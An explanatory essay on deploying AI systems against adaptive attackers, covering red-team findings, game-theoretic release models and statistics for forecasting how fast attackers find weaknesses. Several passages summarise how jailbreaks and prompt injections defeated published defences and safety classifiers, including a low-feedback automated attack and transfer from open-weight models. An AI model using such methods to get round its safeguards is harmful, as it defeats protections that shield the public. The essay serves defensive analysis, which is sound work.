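# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when adversaries will adapt to it

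## How release lets opponents learn

Deploying an AI system means putting it into service, either within a company or for the public. Some systems have opponents, such as people trying to get stolen cards past a bank's fraud detector, or the small number of users who want a general-purpose language model to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. After release, these opponents try the system, see how it responds, tell each other what works and change what they do. The developer's pre-release test score may therefore be out of date within months or even hours. Whoever decides on release has to start from that score and estimate how the system will perform once opponents have adapted.

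An adaptive attacker is an opponent who changes tactics after seeing how a system responds. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a system, such as trained refusals, filters, account bans or identity checks. Many safeguards are classifiers, which are automated systems that sort inputs or outputs into classes such as allowed and blocked. A false positive occurs when a classifier blocks or flags something harmless. False positives limit every defence discussed below, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but make the system useless.

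### Ordinary change and adaptive change

Data change after release for many reasons unrelated to opponents. Developers of safety classifiers normally assume that inputs after deployment will resemble the ones used for calibration. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) lists ordinary shifts in language and adaptive attackers among the things that break this assumption. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where the same behaviours occur in different proportions, from concept drift, where the behaviours themselves change. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, expresses concept drift as a change in p(y|x), the probability that a file with features x is malicious, and its main driver is malware that keeps evolving.

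This vocabulary describes how the data moved but not why, which matters a great deal for a release decision. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose deployment changes the data they later face, uses a distribution map D(θ) to denote the data that a model with parameters θ will face once it is in service. A test before release measures average error on some fixed distribution D. With an adaptive attacker, the relevant error is the average over D(θ), which nobody can sample from until the model is released or someone plays the attacker.

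A rough way to tell the two kinds of change apart is to ask whether the change would have happened if the system had never been released. New slang would have appeared anyway, but spammers would not have reworded their messages to get past this particular filter. Retraining on last month's data catches up with slang because slang does not change in response to the retraining, but spammers change their messages again once the filter is retrained.

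Developers usually simulate attackers with a red team, people or programs that attack a system to find weaknesses so that the developer can report or fix them. The results depend on how good the red team is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models. Some aimed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Others aimed to stop prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material a model reads so that it carries out the attacker's task. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the twelve had success rates near zero, but those evaluations often used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, used large amounts of computing, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one defence, the success rate rose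 from 2% to 96%. They also compared an automated search with human attackers from a competition of more than 500 entrants on a subset of cases. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

The original scores were accurate for the listed attacks but had little bearing on attackers who used others. But Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and deliberately set no tight limit on effort, so their figures do not show how many days a defence would last in service. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap. Defences that did well on 420 fixed cases let through up to 50% of adapted attacks. That comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because the adapted attacks ran on only 40 cases, which were chosen for being vulnerable.

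### Systems to evade and systems to use

The harm this does depends on what opponents want from the system. Sometimes they want to get past it, as with spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, classifies such attacks as "evasion". In other cases, the system is a general model and opponents want to use its dangerous abilities. NIST calls this goal "misuse enablement", which means getting around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a model's use.

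Spammers send spam whether or not a new filter ships, so even a filter that becomes much less effective as they adapt may be better than the old filter or none. A general model, however, can't help attackers until its developer releases it. The relevant harm is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to the system. If a safeguard fails, the release can leave the world worse off than if the developer had never released the model.

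In practice the situations overlap. Developers guard general models with classifiers, so anyone who wants to misuse a model first has to evade its classifiers.

### Four channels of learning

The most obvious way for opponents to learn is by querying the system repeatedly. Anyone who can submit inputs and see verdicts can experiment. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a service on which criminals tested disguised malware against antivirus products and deployed it only once nothing flagged it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that authorities took four domains offering such services offline in May 2025. Malware developers also use legitimate tools for this purpose. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier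 research showing that they often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner raises an alarm.

Attackers can learn to defeat a system's safeguards from very little feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack on the classifiers guarding Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that used only one piece of feedback, whether each input was blocked. Human red-teamers had fully succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers only once in more than 3,700 hours. The automated attack defeated them with about 660,000 queries and $330, and defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries and $210. Both attacks produced a universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour.

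Those prices are misleading on their own. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The accounts were also exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. Watching for suspicious series of queries therefore helps, though probably not permanently. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments on image classifiers that hardened models also need such defences, and that attackers who adapt get past those too.

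Opponents can also copy other people's techniques, which is much easier. *PrompTrend* (2025), a project that tracks jailbreaks posted online, traced 42.9% of first sightings to the chat platform Discord. Defenders who watch only formal repositories see these techniques after a community has refined them. Most posted jailbreaks fail (the ones from Discord worked 2.8% of the time), but an opponent needs only one that works. The developer should therefore worry much more about the fastest person to find a working jailbreak than about the skill of a typical attacker, because everyone else can soon use what that person finds.

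Opponents can also learn by experimenting on their own copy of a model. Open weights are a model's parameters published for download, and the developer can't repair or withdraw the copies afterward. Anyone with a copy can experiment in private, with no query limit and no account to lose. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers who keep their own weights private are still exposed, because CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that attackers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on frontier systems.

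Attackers can also try to rebuild a hosted model by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues treat this mainly as a step towards stronger attacks. In the general case, extracting even a functionally equivalent model takes too much computation to be practical.

The last way opponents learn is from repairs, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that developers had patched 97.1% of a set of catalogued software flaws before public disclosure, by a median of 18 days. During those days, an attacker who reads code changes may know more than the people who depend on the software. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tested how far AI agents can exploit public fixes. They started from 152 candidate flaws with public fixes in Linux, the software at the core of Android phones, and used off-the-shelf models to produce 17 working exploits against Android. The fixes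 for those 17 had taken a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Google's Pixel phones.

A repair can also fail against someone who has read it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and defended the same software in turns, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they were not independent, but in at least one of them the attacker read the patch and then succeeded again.

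This probably applies less to a hosted AI model than the software figures suggest, because the developer can update the model for all users at once and need not publish the change. Attackers see only that an old technique has stopped working, though they can still learn from that and go back to querying the model.

### Discovery time, repair time and two filters

Discovery time and repair time together summarize how well a system resists attackers. Discovery time runs from release, or from the last repair, until attackers find a new weakness they can exploit. Repair time runs from that discovery until the developer has fixed the weakness for all users, including the time the developer takes to notice it.

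Good measurements of discovery time are scarce. Davies reported that the expert effort needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months, though his team still broke every system it tested. He calls this a "pretty rough metric". It measures the hours a skilled team spends, whereas discovery time is calendar time and depends on how many people are trying and how hard. A single system can also have several discovery times. In the same testing, jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours and those for other harmful content took 10 minutes.

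An invented example shows why these times can matter more than the launch score. A company must choose between two filters for the next 100 days, with the same number of attacks each day. Filter A blocks 99% of attacks at launch and 60% once opponents adapt. Filter B blocks 95% at launch and 90% once they adapt. On launch results, A looks far better because it lets through one attack in a hundred, while B lets through five.

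Now suppose opponents adapt on day 10. Filter A blocks 99% of attacks for 10 days and 60% for the other 90, an average of 63.9%. Filter B averages 90.5%, so A lets through nearly four times as many attacks. If adaptation comes on day T, A averages 60 + 0.39T per cent and B averages 90 + 0.05T per cent. The two are equal when 0.34T = 30, at about day 88.

| Opponents adapt on day | Filter A, average blocked | Filter B, average blocked |
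|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.9% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 79.5% | 92.5% |
| 88 | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| 95 | 97.1% | 94.8% |

Filter A is the better choice only if opponents take more than about 88 of the 100 days to adapt. Fast repairs can also make it the better choice. If each repair restores both filters to their launch performance and opponents then start again, A is better only if it stays unbroken for more than about 88% of the time. If opponents take 30 days to discover how to break it, each repair must take less than 4 days.

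Real defences show something like this pattern. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that techniques for making machine-learning cybersecurity systems harder to deceive often make them less accurate, because they stop the systems from using some patterns that are informative but easy to fake. The same trade-off explains filter B's lower score at launch.

Saul and colleagues compared two malware detectors, with more encouraging results. One judged files by their static contents, which malware authors can easily alter. The other, Trident, also used records of what each program did when run in isolation, and behaviour is harder to change without spoiling the attack. Both started with an F1 score of 0.975, so a launch test would have shown no difference between them. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)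 After a year of newer malware, the static detector had fallen to 0.91, while Trident was still at 0.975. Trident's later score may be inflated, though, because the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and Trident relies on a much later language model, which may have picked up knowledge of those programs in training.

Some defences still work after attackers adapt. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) let attackers refine their attacks against a finished guard for AI agents. Attacks on privacy and data flow succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% with no guard. In the hardest of the six risk families, attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% with no guard. The attackers had only three rounds of refinement, so these figures are probably optimistic for a system that will be in service for months. They also show that one guard can behave like filter B against one kind of attack and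 offer very little protection against another.

### The decision

The developer can release the system, release it to a limited group, delay, redesign it, or not release it. Formal treatments model this decision as a game because each choice changes what opponents can learn. Limited release means fewer people can query the system, and each is easier to identify. Delay gives the developer time for red-teaming and repairs. It uses up little of the time opponents need to find weaknesses, because they learn slowly about a system they cannot reach. Redesign may sacrifice some performance at launch for a defence that decays less, as in replacing filter A with filter B. Withholding a general model forgoes its benefits but prevents any uplift it would give opponents, while withholding a filter leaves attackers facing whatever defences, if any, were already there.

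## Modelling the release as a game

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to deploy a new fraud detector. To treat the decision as a game, the bank has to write down who the players are, what each can do, what each knows when choosing, and what every outcome is worth to each player.

The players are the bank and the people with stolen cards. The bank chooses a detector, which may be the one it already has, and how suspicious a payment must look before the detector blocks it. The fraudsters then carry on, disguise their payments, or give up. They can see which of their payments go through, but the bank has to choose before it sees any disguises. The bank's payoff is the fraud it prevents, minus the cost of running the detector and of blocking honest customers. The fraudsters' payoff is the money they get, minus the cost of the disguise. Honest customers affect the bank's payoff but aren't players,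 because they aren't trying to get round the detector. For a general-purpose model, the developer also chooses who gets access, and its payoff has to include the harm from any uplift.

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a move and the other (the follower) responds after seeing it. *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025), which models an attacker and a defender this way, lists the conditions: the players move in sequence, each knows all the earlier moves, and both know each other's payoffs. The analyst solves the game backwards, working out the follower's best reply to each move the leader could make, then picking the move that leaves the leader best off given that reply. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the leader is an AI laboratory and its move is its release policy.

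The deployer usually moves first because attackers can wait for a release and then study it, while the deployer can't study attacks on a system that nobody is using yet. The order can change after release. A developer who notices an attack on a hosted model and updates the model is responding to the attackers, who will then respond to the update.

Moving first can help, as a small example in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) shows. Each cell shows the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

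| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays A, which gives it more than B whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader can visibly commit to B, the follower switches to D and the leader gets 3. The leader does better still by committing to a coin toss between A and B. The follower then expects 1 from D and only 0.5 from C, so it plays D and the leader averages 3.5. The leader can raise the probability of A to two-thirds, which makes the follower indifferent between C and D, and average about 3.67 as long as the follower still picks D.

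### Two games between spammers and filters

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, wrote one of the earliest games of this kind for a machine-learning classifier. Let x be an email, y its true class (spam or not), A(x) the email after the spammer has altered it, and C the filter's verdict. The filter's designer and the spammer each try to maximise an average over all emails:

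Designer: Σ P(x, y) · [ u_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ V_i ]

Spammer: Σ P(x, y) · [ u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

Here u_C and u_A are the values of a verdict to each side, V_i is the cost of measuring feature i of an email (summed over the features the filter uses), and W is the spammer's cost of making the changes. The spammer alters an email only if some alteration would get it past the filter at a cost below the value of delivery.

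The designer can use this fact. For each email x′ that arrives, an adversary-aware filter works out which original spam emails the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

An email can look innocent word by word and still score badly, because it is just what disguised spam would look like.

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game and tested it on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam ones. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam email delivered and lost 1 for each word added. The designer lost 1 point for each spam email missed and 10 for each legitimate email blocked. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. An adversary-aware filter missed 93 of the altered emails and blocked no legitimate ones. When the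 spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

This is less encouraging for a release decision than it looks, because the filter moves last. The spammer tailors the emails to the ordinary filter and assumes that nobody expects it, while the designer knows the spammer's costs and method exactly. A bank is in the designer's position when it repairs a detector after studying an attack, but not when it releases a new one and waits. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep taking turns, and the filter's performance never settled. The filter learned to treat the words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a round without them the filter stopped treating them that way. The adversary-aware filter still beat the ordinary one in every round, although the spammer kept treating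 it as an ordinary filter.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the designer move first. Write θ for the filter's parameters, x_i for a past email, and x_i′ for what its sender turns it into once the filter is known. Each side now tries to minimise a cost:

Designer: Σ c_i · L(f_θ(x_i′), y_i) + (ρ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Senders: Σ k_i · M(f_θ(x_i′), y_i) + (r/2n) · Σ ‖φ(x_i′) − φ(x_i)‖²

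The function f_θ gives an email's spam score. L is the designer's loss when the score is wrong, M is the senders' loss when the score is high, and c_i and k_i weight the n emails by importance. The last term in the designer's objective keeps the filter simple. The last term in the senders' objective penalizes them for moving an email's features φ away from the original, and r sets the size of the penalty. The designer picks the θ that minimizes its objective, given that the senders will respond by minimizing theirs. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the designer plans for the one that is worst for the designer. The senders' objective is in effect a guess at D(θ), the data the filter will face once deployed.

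Brückner and Scheffer could instead have assumed that senders want to do the recipient as much damage as possible, but that is too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants money and the recipient's loss is only a by-product. They could also have looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. That suits players who move simultaneously, but the equilibrium strategy is no longer a safe choice if the attacker can probe the filter first, if there are several equilibria, or if the attacker doesn't play the equilibrium strategy.

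They trained filters on 400 emails at a time, drawn from the 4,000 oldest in each of four collections, and tested them on the later mail in date order. Counting only statistically significant differences, the best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. It was about level with a filter based on Nash equilibrium (16 wins, 14 losses) but clearly beat a Stackelberg filter that assumed maximally harmful senders (48 wins, 9 losses), so getting the opponent's motives roughly right seems to matter more than the order of moves. On a collection that spanned only a few months, the game-based filters had no significant advantage over logistic regression, probably because senders had changed little.

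The test benefits from using later emails written by real spammers, but those spammers were adapting to the filters they faced at the time and had never seen the ones under test. The results therefore show that planning for evasion helps a filter keep working as spam changes, but not how well it would work against spammers trying to evade that filter in particular.

The penalty r for changing an email is also hard to estimate. When Brückner and Scheffer set it at 4, their model had senders adding about 15 words to each spam email and removing about 18. At 1,024, senders added fewer than one word and removed fewer than one. For their tests, Brückner and Scheffer tuned such settings on past mail. A designer can always do the same, but past mail may be a poor guide to how much effort spammers will put into evading a new filter.

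### Randomising in front of an observer

*Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which one patrol guards two identical sites. An attack on a guarded site is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on an unguarded site is worth −20 and 30. If the patrol always guards the same site, an attacker who has watched for a while hits the other one and the defender loses 20. If the patrol chooses by coin toss each day, the attacker can learn the odds but not that day's result. The defender's average loss falls to 7.5 and the attacker's average gain falls from 30 to 10. With enough patrols to guard each site 75% of the time, the attacker gains nothing on average.

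Committing to a fixed choice can be disastrous, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a general result that being able to commit to probabilities never lowers the leader's equilibrium payoff.

Passenger screening shows what happens when a defender picks people by a rule instead. From 1999, US airports used a system called CAPS to select passengers for a thorough search according to a secret profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, compared it with random selection. They assumed that staff could search 8% of passengers thoroughly, that a thorough search would catch an attacker 75% of the time, and that ordinary screening would do so 25% of the time. Random selection then catches

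0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

of attackers. Under the profile system, the profile chooses 6% of passengers and chance chooses the other 2%. If the profile flags an attacker with probability c, the system catches

0.75 × (0.02 + c) + 0.25 × (0.98 − c) = 26% + 0.5c.

If the profile flags half of all attackers (c = 50%), the system catches 51% of them, far more than random selection would. But passengers can tell when they have been searched, so a group can use harmless trips to learn which of its members the profile ignores. If it sends only those people, c falls towards zero and the system catches 26%, which is worse than random selection. (Chakrabarti and Strauss put the gap at four percentage points, but their own figures give three.) The profile is better than random selection only while c stays above 6%. In their simulations, the profile did worse than random selection once a group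 waited until a member had passed four times without being flagged.

The 75% and 25% were arbitrary, and a three-point gap is small. The profile would still do far better than random selection against attackers who never test it. The argument also assumes that the group includes someone the profile ignores, that the group loses almost nothing by making test trips, and that a person's score stays much the same from one trip to the next. A terrorist cell would find those conditions hard to meet, but someone with several chatbot accounts could meet them easily. Chakrabarti and Strauss's other finding depends less on these assumptions. If ordinary screening catches 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection catches 42.8% overall, because everyone goes through ordinary screening and no one can learn to avoid it.

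Police at Los Angeles International Airport began randomising vehicle checkpoints with a program called ARMOR in August 2007, and dog patrols that November. Pita and colleagues built it as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the police don't know what type of attacker they face and assign each type a probability. Let x_i be the chance of using patrol plan i, p_k the probability of attacker type k, and j(k) the target that type k likes best after observing those chances. ARMOR chooses the x_i to maximise

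Σ_k p_k · Σ_i x_i · R_k(i, j(k)),

where R_k is the payoff to the police. Valuable sites get more cover, but no site becomes safe to attack merely because it matters less.

In one test, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored 1.37, while six teams that chose terminals with equal probability scored −1.47. ARMOR was bound to score higher, since Pita and colleagues scored both schedules with the payoffs that ARMOR maximises, but the size of the gap suggests that weighting the sites helps a lot if those payoffs are about right. The evidence from the field is thin. Police had previously alternated their checkpoints predictably, so the new schedules were surely harder to anticipate. Police also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, but Pita and colleagues did not credit the program with the arrests because they had no controlled comparison.

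Randomised security protects an airport partly because an attacker who gets caught doesn't get another try. Someone blocked by a language model's filter may be able to try again. If the filter blocks each attempt with an independent probability of 90%, someone who can retry freely has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. A developer probably gains more by randomising something that sets attackers back badly, such as which accounts staff review and ban.

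### Systems that give themselves away when used

Sometimes a deployer can keep a system secret only by not using it. A bank's fraud team might find a pattern that reliably identifies stolen cards, but know that fraudsters will change their habits soon after the bank starts using it to block payments. The team then has to decide whether this month's fraud is bad enough to justify revealing the pattern.

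Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out the answer for an attacker who holds a secret way into a rival's computers, and the mathematics is the same for the bank. In each period the owner sees the current stakes s, meaning what one use would gain now. The owner knows how often high and low stakes occur but not when they will come. The other quantities are:

- stealth S, the probability that the method will still work next period if the owner uses it now;
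- persistence P, the probability that it will still work next period if the owner doesn't;
- the discount w, the value today of one unit of gain a period from now;
- the threshold T, the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it;
- G(T), the mean gain when the owner does use it.

Let V be the value of holding the method before the period's stakes are known. With probability Pr(s≥T), the stakes are high enough. The owner then gains G(T) on average and still has a working method next period with probability S, which is worth wSV today. Otherwise the owner gains nothing now and has a working method next period with probability P, worth wPV. So

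V = Pr(s≥T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s≥T))wPV.

V is on both sides because the owner faces the same problem again next period. Collecting the terms gives

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with w = 0.9 and P = 0.9. If S = 0.5 and the owner acts on stakes of 3 or more, then Pr(s≥T) is 4/6 and G(T) is 4.5. The numerator is 3 and the denominator is 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43, so V is about 6.98. V is calculated the same way for the other thresholds.

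| Threshold T | V when S = 0.5 | V when S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 6.80 | 4.22 |
| 3 | **6.98** | 4.48 |
| 4 | 6.76 | **4.55** |
| 5 | 5.91 | 4.26 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.23 |

The best threshold is 3 when the method has an even chance of surviving use, and 4 when use nearly always ruins it. The owner gains s by using the method now but lowers its expected future value by w(P − S)V, so the owner should use it only when s is larger than that loss. The loss is about 2.5 when S = 0.5 and about 3.3 when S = 0.1.

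The owner should therefore wait for higher stakes when persistence is high and use the method sooner when stealth is high. The owner should also be more patient when the stakes are occasionally very high. For example, if the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and S is 0.5 as before, the owner should wait for one of the top two values rather than one of the top four. If the stakes never change, as Axelrod and Iliev suggest is true for thieves who sell card data, the owner should use the method immediately and for as long as it works.

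A quiet period after release is therefore weak evidence of safety. Thieves who can profit steadily from a weakness will exploit it as soon as they find it, and the deployer will hear about it fairly soon. But an attacker saving a weakness for a rare, high-stakes occasion will leave no trace until then. A developer who sees only petty misuse of its model can't conclude that its attackers can't do worse.

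Axelrod and Iliev gave rough benchmarks for the inputs. Other researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of certain browser flaws within three years, which implies a persistence close to 1, and attacks on previously unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average. Both figures are well over a decade old. Axelrod and Iliev expected that more searching for flaws would lower persistence and make owners act sooner, and automated searches by AI presumably have the same effect.

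Their case studies test the model only loosely. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, fits well because it relied on four unknown flaws at once, so it probably had low persistence, and its designers used it promptly in a high-stakes dispute. China's 2010 halt of rare-earth exports to Japan doesn't fit. China used up a durable source of leverage in a dispute over the detention of a fishing captain, and Axelrod and Iliev concluded that it had acted too early. They estimated persistence and stealth after the fact, and when a case didn't fit the model, they blamed the decision-maker. They may have been right about China, but four cases interpreted this way can't show how well the model predicts.

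The model also represents the opponent as two fixed probabilities, S and P. A real opponent can lower both by looking harder for a method it suspects. Axelrod and Iliev called for a version in which both sides make choices.

### When the assumptions fail

All these models need payoffs, and nobody knows the attacker's. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs. They admitted this was unlikely but thought each side could make a rough guess. At Los Angeles airport, security experts supplied the payoffs for both the police and the attackers.

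A later paper with the same main title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), calls such common knowledge unrealistic in security. It uses adversarial risk analysis instead. The defender expresses uncertainty about the attacker's costs and aims as probabilities, uses them to calculate how likely each attack is, and chooses the best response to that forecast. The defender is still guessing, but the guess is explicit, so other people can dispute it.

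The patrol example shows how much a wrong guess about the attacker's gain can matter. An attacker who would lose 10 if caught and gain 30 otherwise stops attacking when guards cover the site 75% of the time. If the gain is really 10, 50% coverage is enough, and if it is 50, the guards need 83%. A Bayesian defender weights these possibilities by their probabilities and may accept some risk from an attacker with the most to gain. A robust defender plans for the worst case in the range and covers the site 83% of the time. Planning for the worst case can lead to poor results, as the record of Brückner and Scheffer's filter for maximally harmful senders suggests. It makes more sense when the worst case is catastrophic and no one can put a credible probability on it.

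The models also tend to assume one opponent. Brückner and Scheffer merged all email senders, including honest ones, into a single player, while ARMOR allowed for several types of attacker. ARMOR's schedules barely changed as the share of one attacker type went from 10% to 90%, which is reassuring for police who can only guess at the mix. But in ARMOR each type responds separately, whereas people who misuse language models copy each other's jailbreaks. A developer who models amateurs and experts as separate types should therefore assume that amateurs will acquire the experts' techniques after a short delay.

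Real opponents do not always find their best reply. A quantal-response model allows for this by assuming that attackers choose better options more often, but not every time. *Pure or Unstable* (2026), a paper on Stackelberg commitments, cites a US Coast Guard patrol planner built this way. Allowing for mistakes matters most when a plan works only if the attacker calculates correctly. For example, a schedule that makes a site just barely unattractive will deter an attacker who calculates perfectly, but may not deter one who makes mistakes.

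Full observation is usually an exaggeration too, but it is a sensible assumption for a deployer who hopes to keep a weakness hidden. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a classifier perfectly, and studied how attackers could learn enough about one to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple linear classifiers, so an attacker may need far less than full knowledge.

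A deployer who relies on deterrence can be wrong to assume that adversaries know its policy. In Pita and colleagues' payoff table, the leader who commits to a coin toss earns 3.5 only because the follower sees the commitment and changes course. If the follower misses the commitment and still plays C, the leader averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would have earned without committing. Likewise, a policy of reviewing accounts at random deters only people who know about it, so a developer may want to announce the policy while keeping the details of its filters private.

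Even with good estimates of all this, someone still has to work out the attacker's best reply, and no formula can give it for a large AI system. In their image-classifier experiments, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find it, training attacks and defences that adjusted to each other. They treated the contest as zero-sum, with one side's gain equal to the other's loss. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate separate payoffs, but a defence trained this way is prepared for an opponent who wants only to beat it, not for one who will leave when the attack is no longer worth the effort.

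## Forecasting attacks from red-team tests

To use any of these games, a developer has to estimate how soon attackers will find a weakness. Before release, its best evidence is usually how long its own testers took to find one.

Red teams often report only the share of attacks that worked, which isn't enough for a forecast. The developer should also record each tester's skill, tools and access, and the hours they spent before their first success, or their total hours if they never succeeded. It has to define success in advance, because getting one bad answer out of a model is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

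### From testers' hours to days after release

Suppose five testers each get up to 40 hours to break a system. Three succeed, after 6, 20 and 35 hours, and two run out of time. Statisticians call the last two results censored: each tester would have needed more than 40 hours, but nobody knows how much more. Leaving them out gives an average of about 20 hours per success, and counting them as successes at 40 hours gives 28. Both figures are too low. If testers succeed at a constant rate λ, the right estimate divides the successes by everybody's hours:

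λ = 3 / (6 + 20 + 35 + 40 + 40) = 3/141 ≈ 0.021 per hour,

or one success per 47 hours.

The rate may not be constant, though. A more flexible curve is the Weibull, in which the probability that a tester has still not succeeded after t hours is

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k).

Here η sets the time scale and k sets the shape. When k is 1, the success rate is constant. When k is above 1, testers become more likely to succeed as they get to know the system. When k is below 1, the easy successes come early, and testers who miss them tend to stay stuck. To fit the curve, the developer picks the η and k that make the observed results most probable. Each success contributes the density −S′(t) at the hour it happened, and each unfinished attempt contributes S(40).

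Five results provide very little information about k, which matters a great deal when there are many attackers. If n attackers work separately, the chance that none has succeeded after t hours each is S(t)^n, so the first success comes n^(1/k) times sooner than it would with one attacker. For 100 attackers, that factor is 100 if k is 1, 10 if k is 2, and 10,000 if k is 0.5. If the 100 attackers instead pool everything they learn, they resemble one very fast searcher and succeed about 100 times sooner whatever k is.

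If the success rate is constant, the developer can convert attackers' hours into tester-hours. Suppose it expects 200 amateurs, who each spend 5 hours a week and work at 5% of a tester's rate, and 10 experts, who each spend 10 hours a week and work at the full rate. The amateurs contribute 50 tester-hours a week and the experts 100. At 0.021 successes per hour, attackers would find about 3.2 weaknesses a week, with the first after about two days. If better tools made the experts four times as productive, the first would come after about 18 hours.

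The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly guesses. A developer can measure the 5% by hiring amateurs as well as experts, but it can't know how many attackers there will be. Testers may also have advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that outside testers could see the classifiers' labels in real time, as well as the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Testers with that access can probably do in an hour what would take an attacker several, so a forecast based on their results will be too pessimistic unless the developer corrects for the difference. The developer also needs further estimates to turn the forecast number of finds into expected harm.

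### When testers find nothing

If testers find nothing, dividing successes by hours gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe. But the developer can still work out how high the rate might be. With a constant rate and independent hours, the probability of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−λT). After 1,000 hours without a find, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

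e^(−1,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/1,000 = 0.003 per hour.

At that rate, 10,000 hours of comparable effort after release would yield 30 finds. A popular model could attract that much effort quickly, since 1,000 people would need only ten hours each.

Thirty is the top of the range, and the same test is also consistent with a system that has no weaknesses. To get a single probability, the developer has to say how plausible it considered each rate before the test. If it considered all rates equally plausible, the chance of no finds in another s hours is T/(T + s), which is 50% for the next 1,000 hours and 9% for the next 10,000. Another standard assumption gives low rates more weight, in proportion to 1/√λ. The chance is then √(T/(T + s)), or 30% for the next 10,000 hours. The two forecasts for 10,000 hours differ by about a factor of three because they start from different assumptions, which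 the test did not check.

To be 95% confident that attackers have at most a 5% chance of finding anything in 10,000 hours, the developer would have to show that the rate of finds is below 0.0000051 per hour. That would take about 584,000 hours of testing without a find, which is 58 times the attackers' effort and roughly a year of full-time work for 290 people. Human testing alone therefore can't show that a system will survive attack on a large scale, though it can expose a weak system.

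All of this assumes constant rates, equal skill and independent hours. The independence assumption probably fails most often. Suppose the 1,000 hours came from ten testers at one firm, who each spent 100 hours on the same list of ideas. In the worst case, nine of them added no evidence. The developer then has only 100 hours of evidence, the upper bound rises to 0.03 finds per hour, and 10,000 hours of attacks after release could yield 300 finds.

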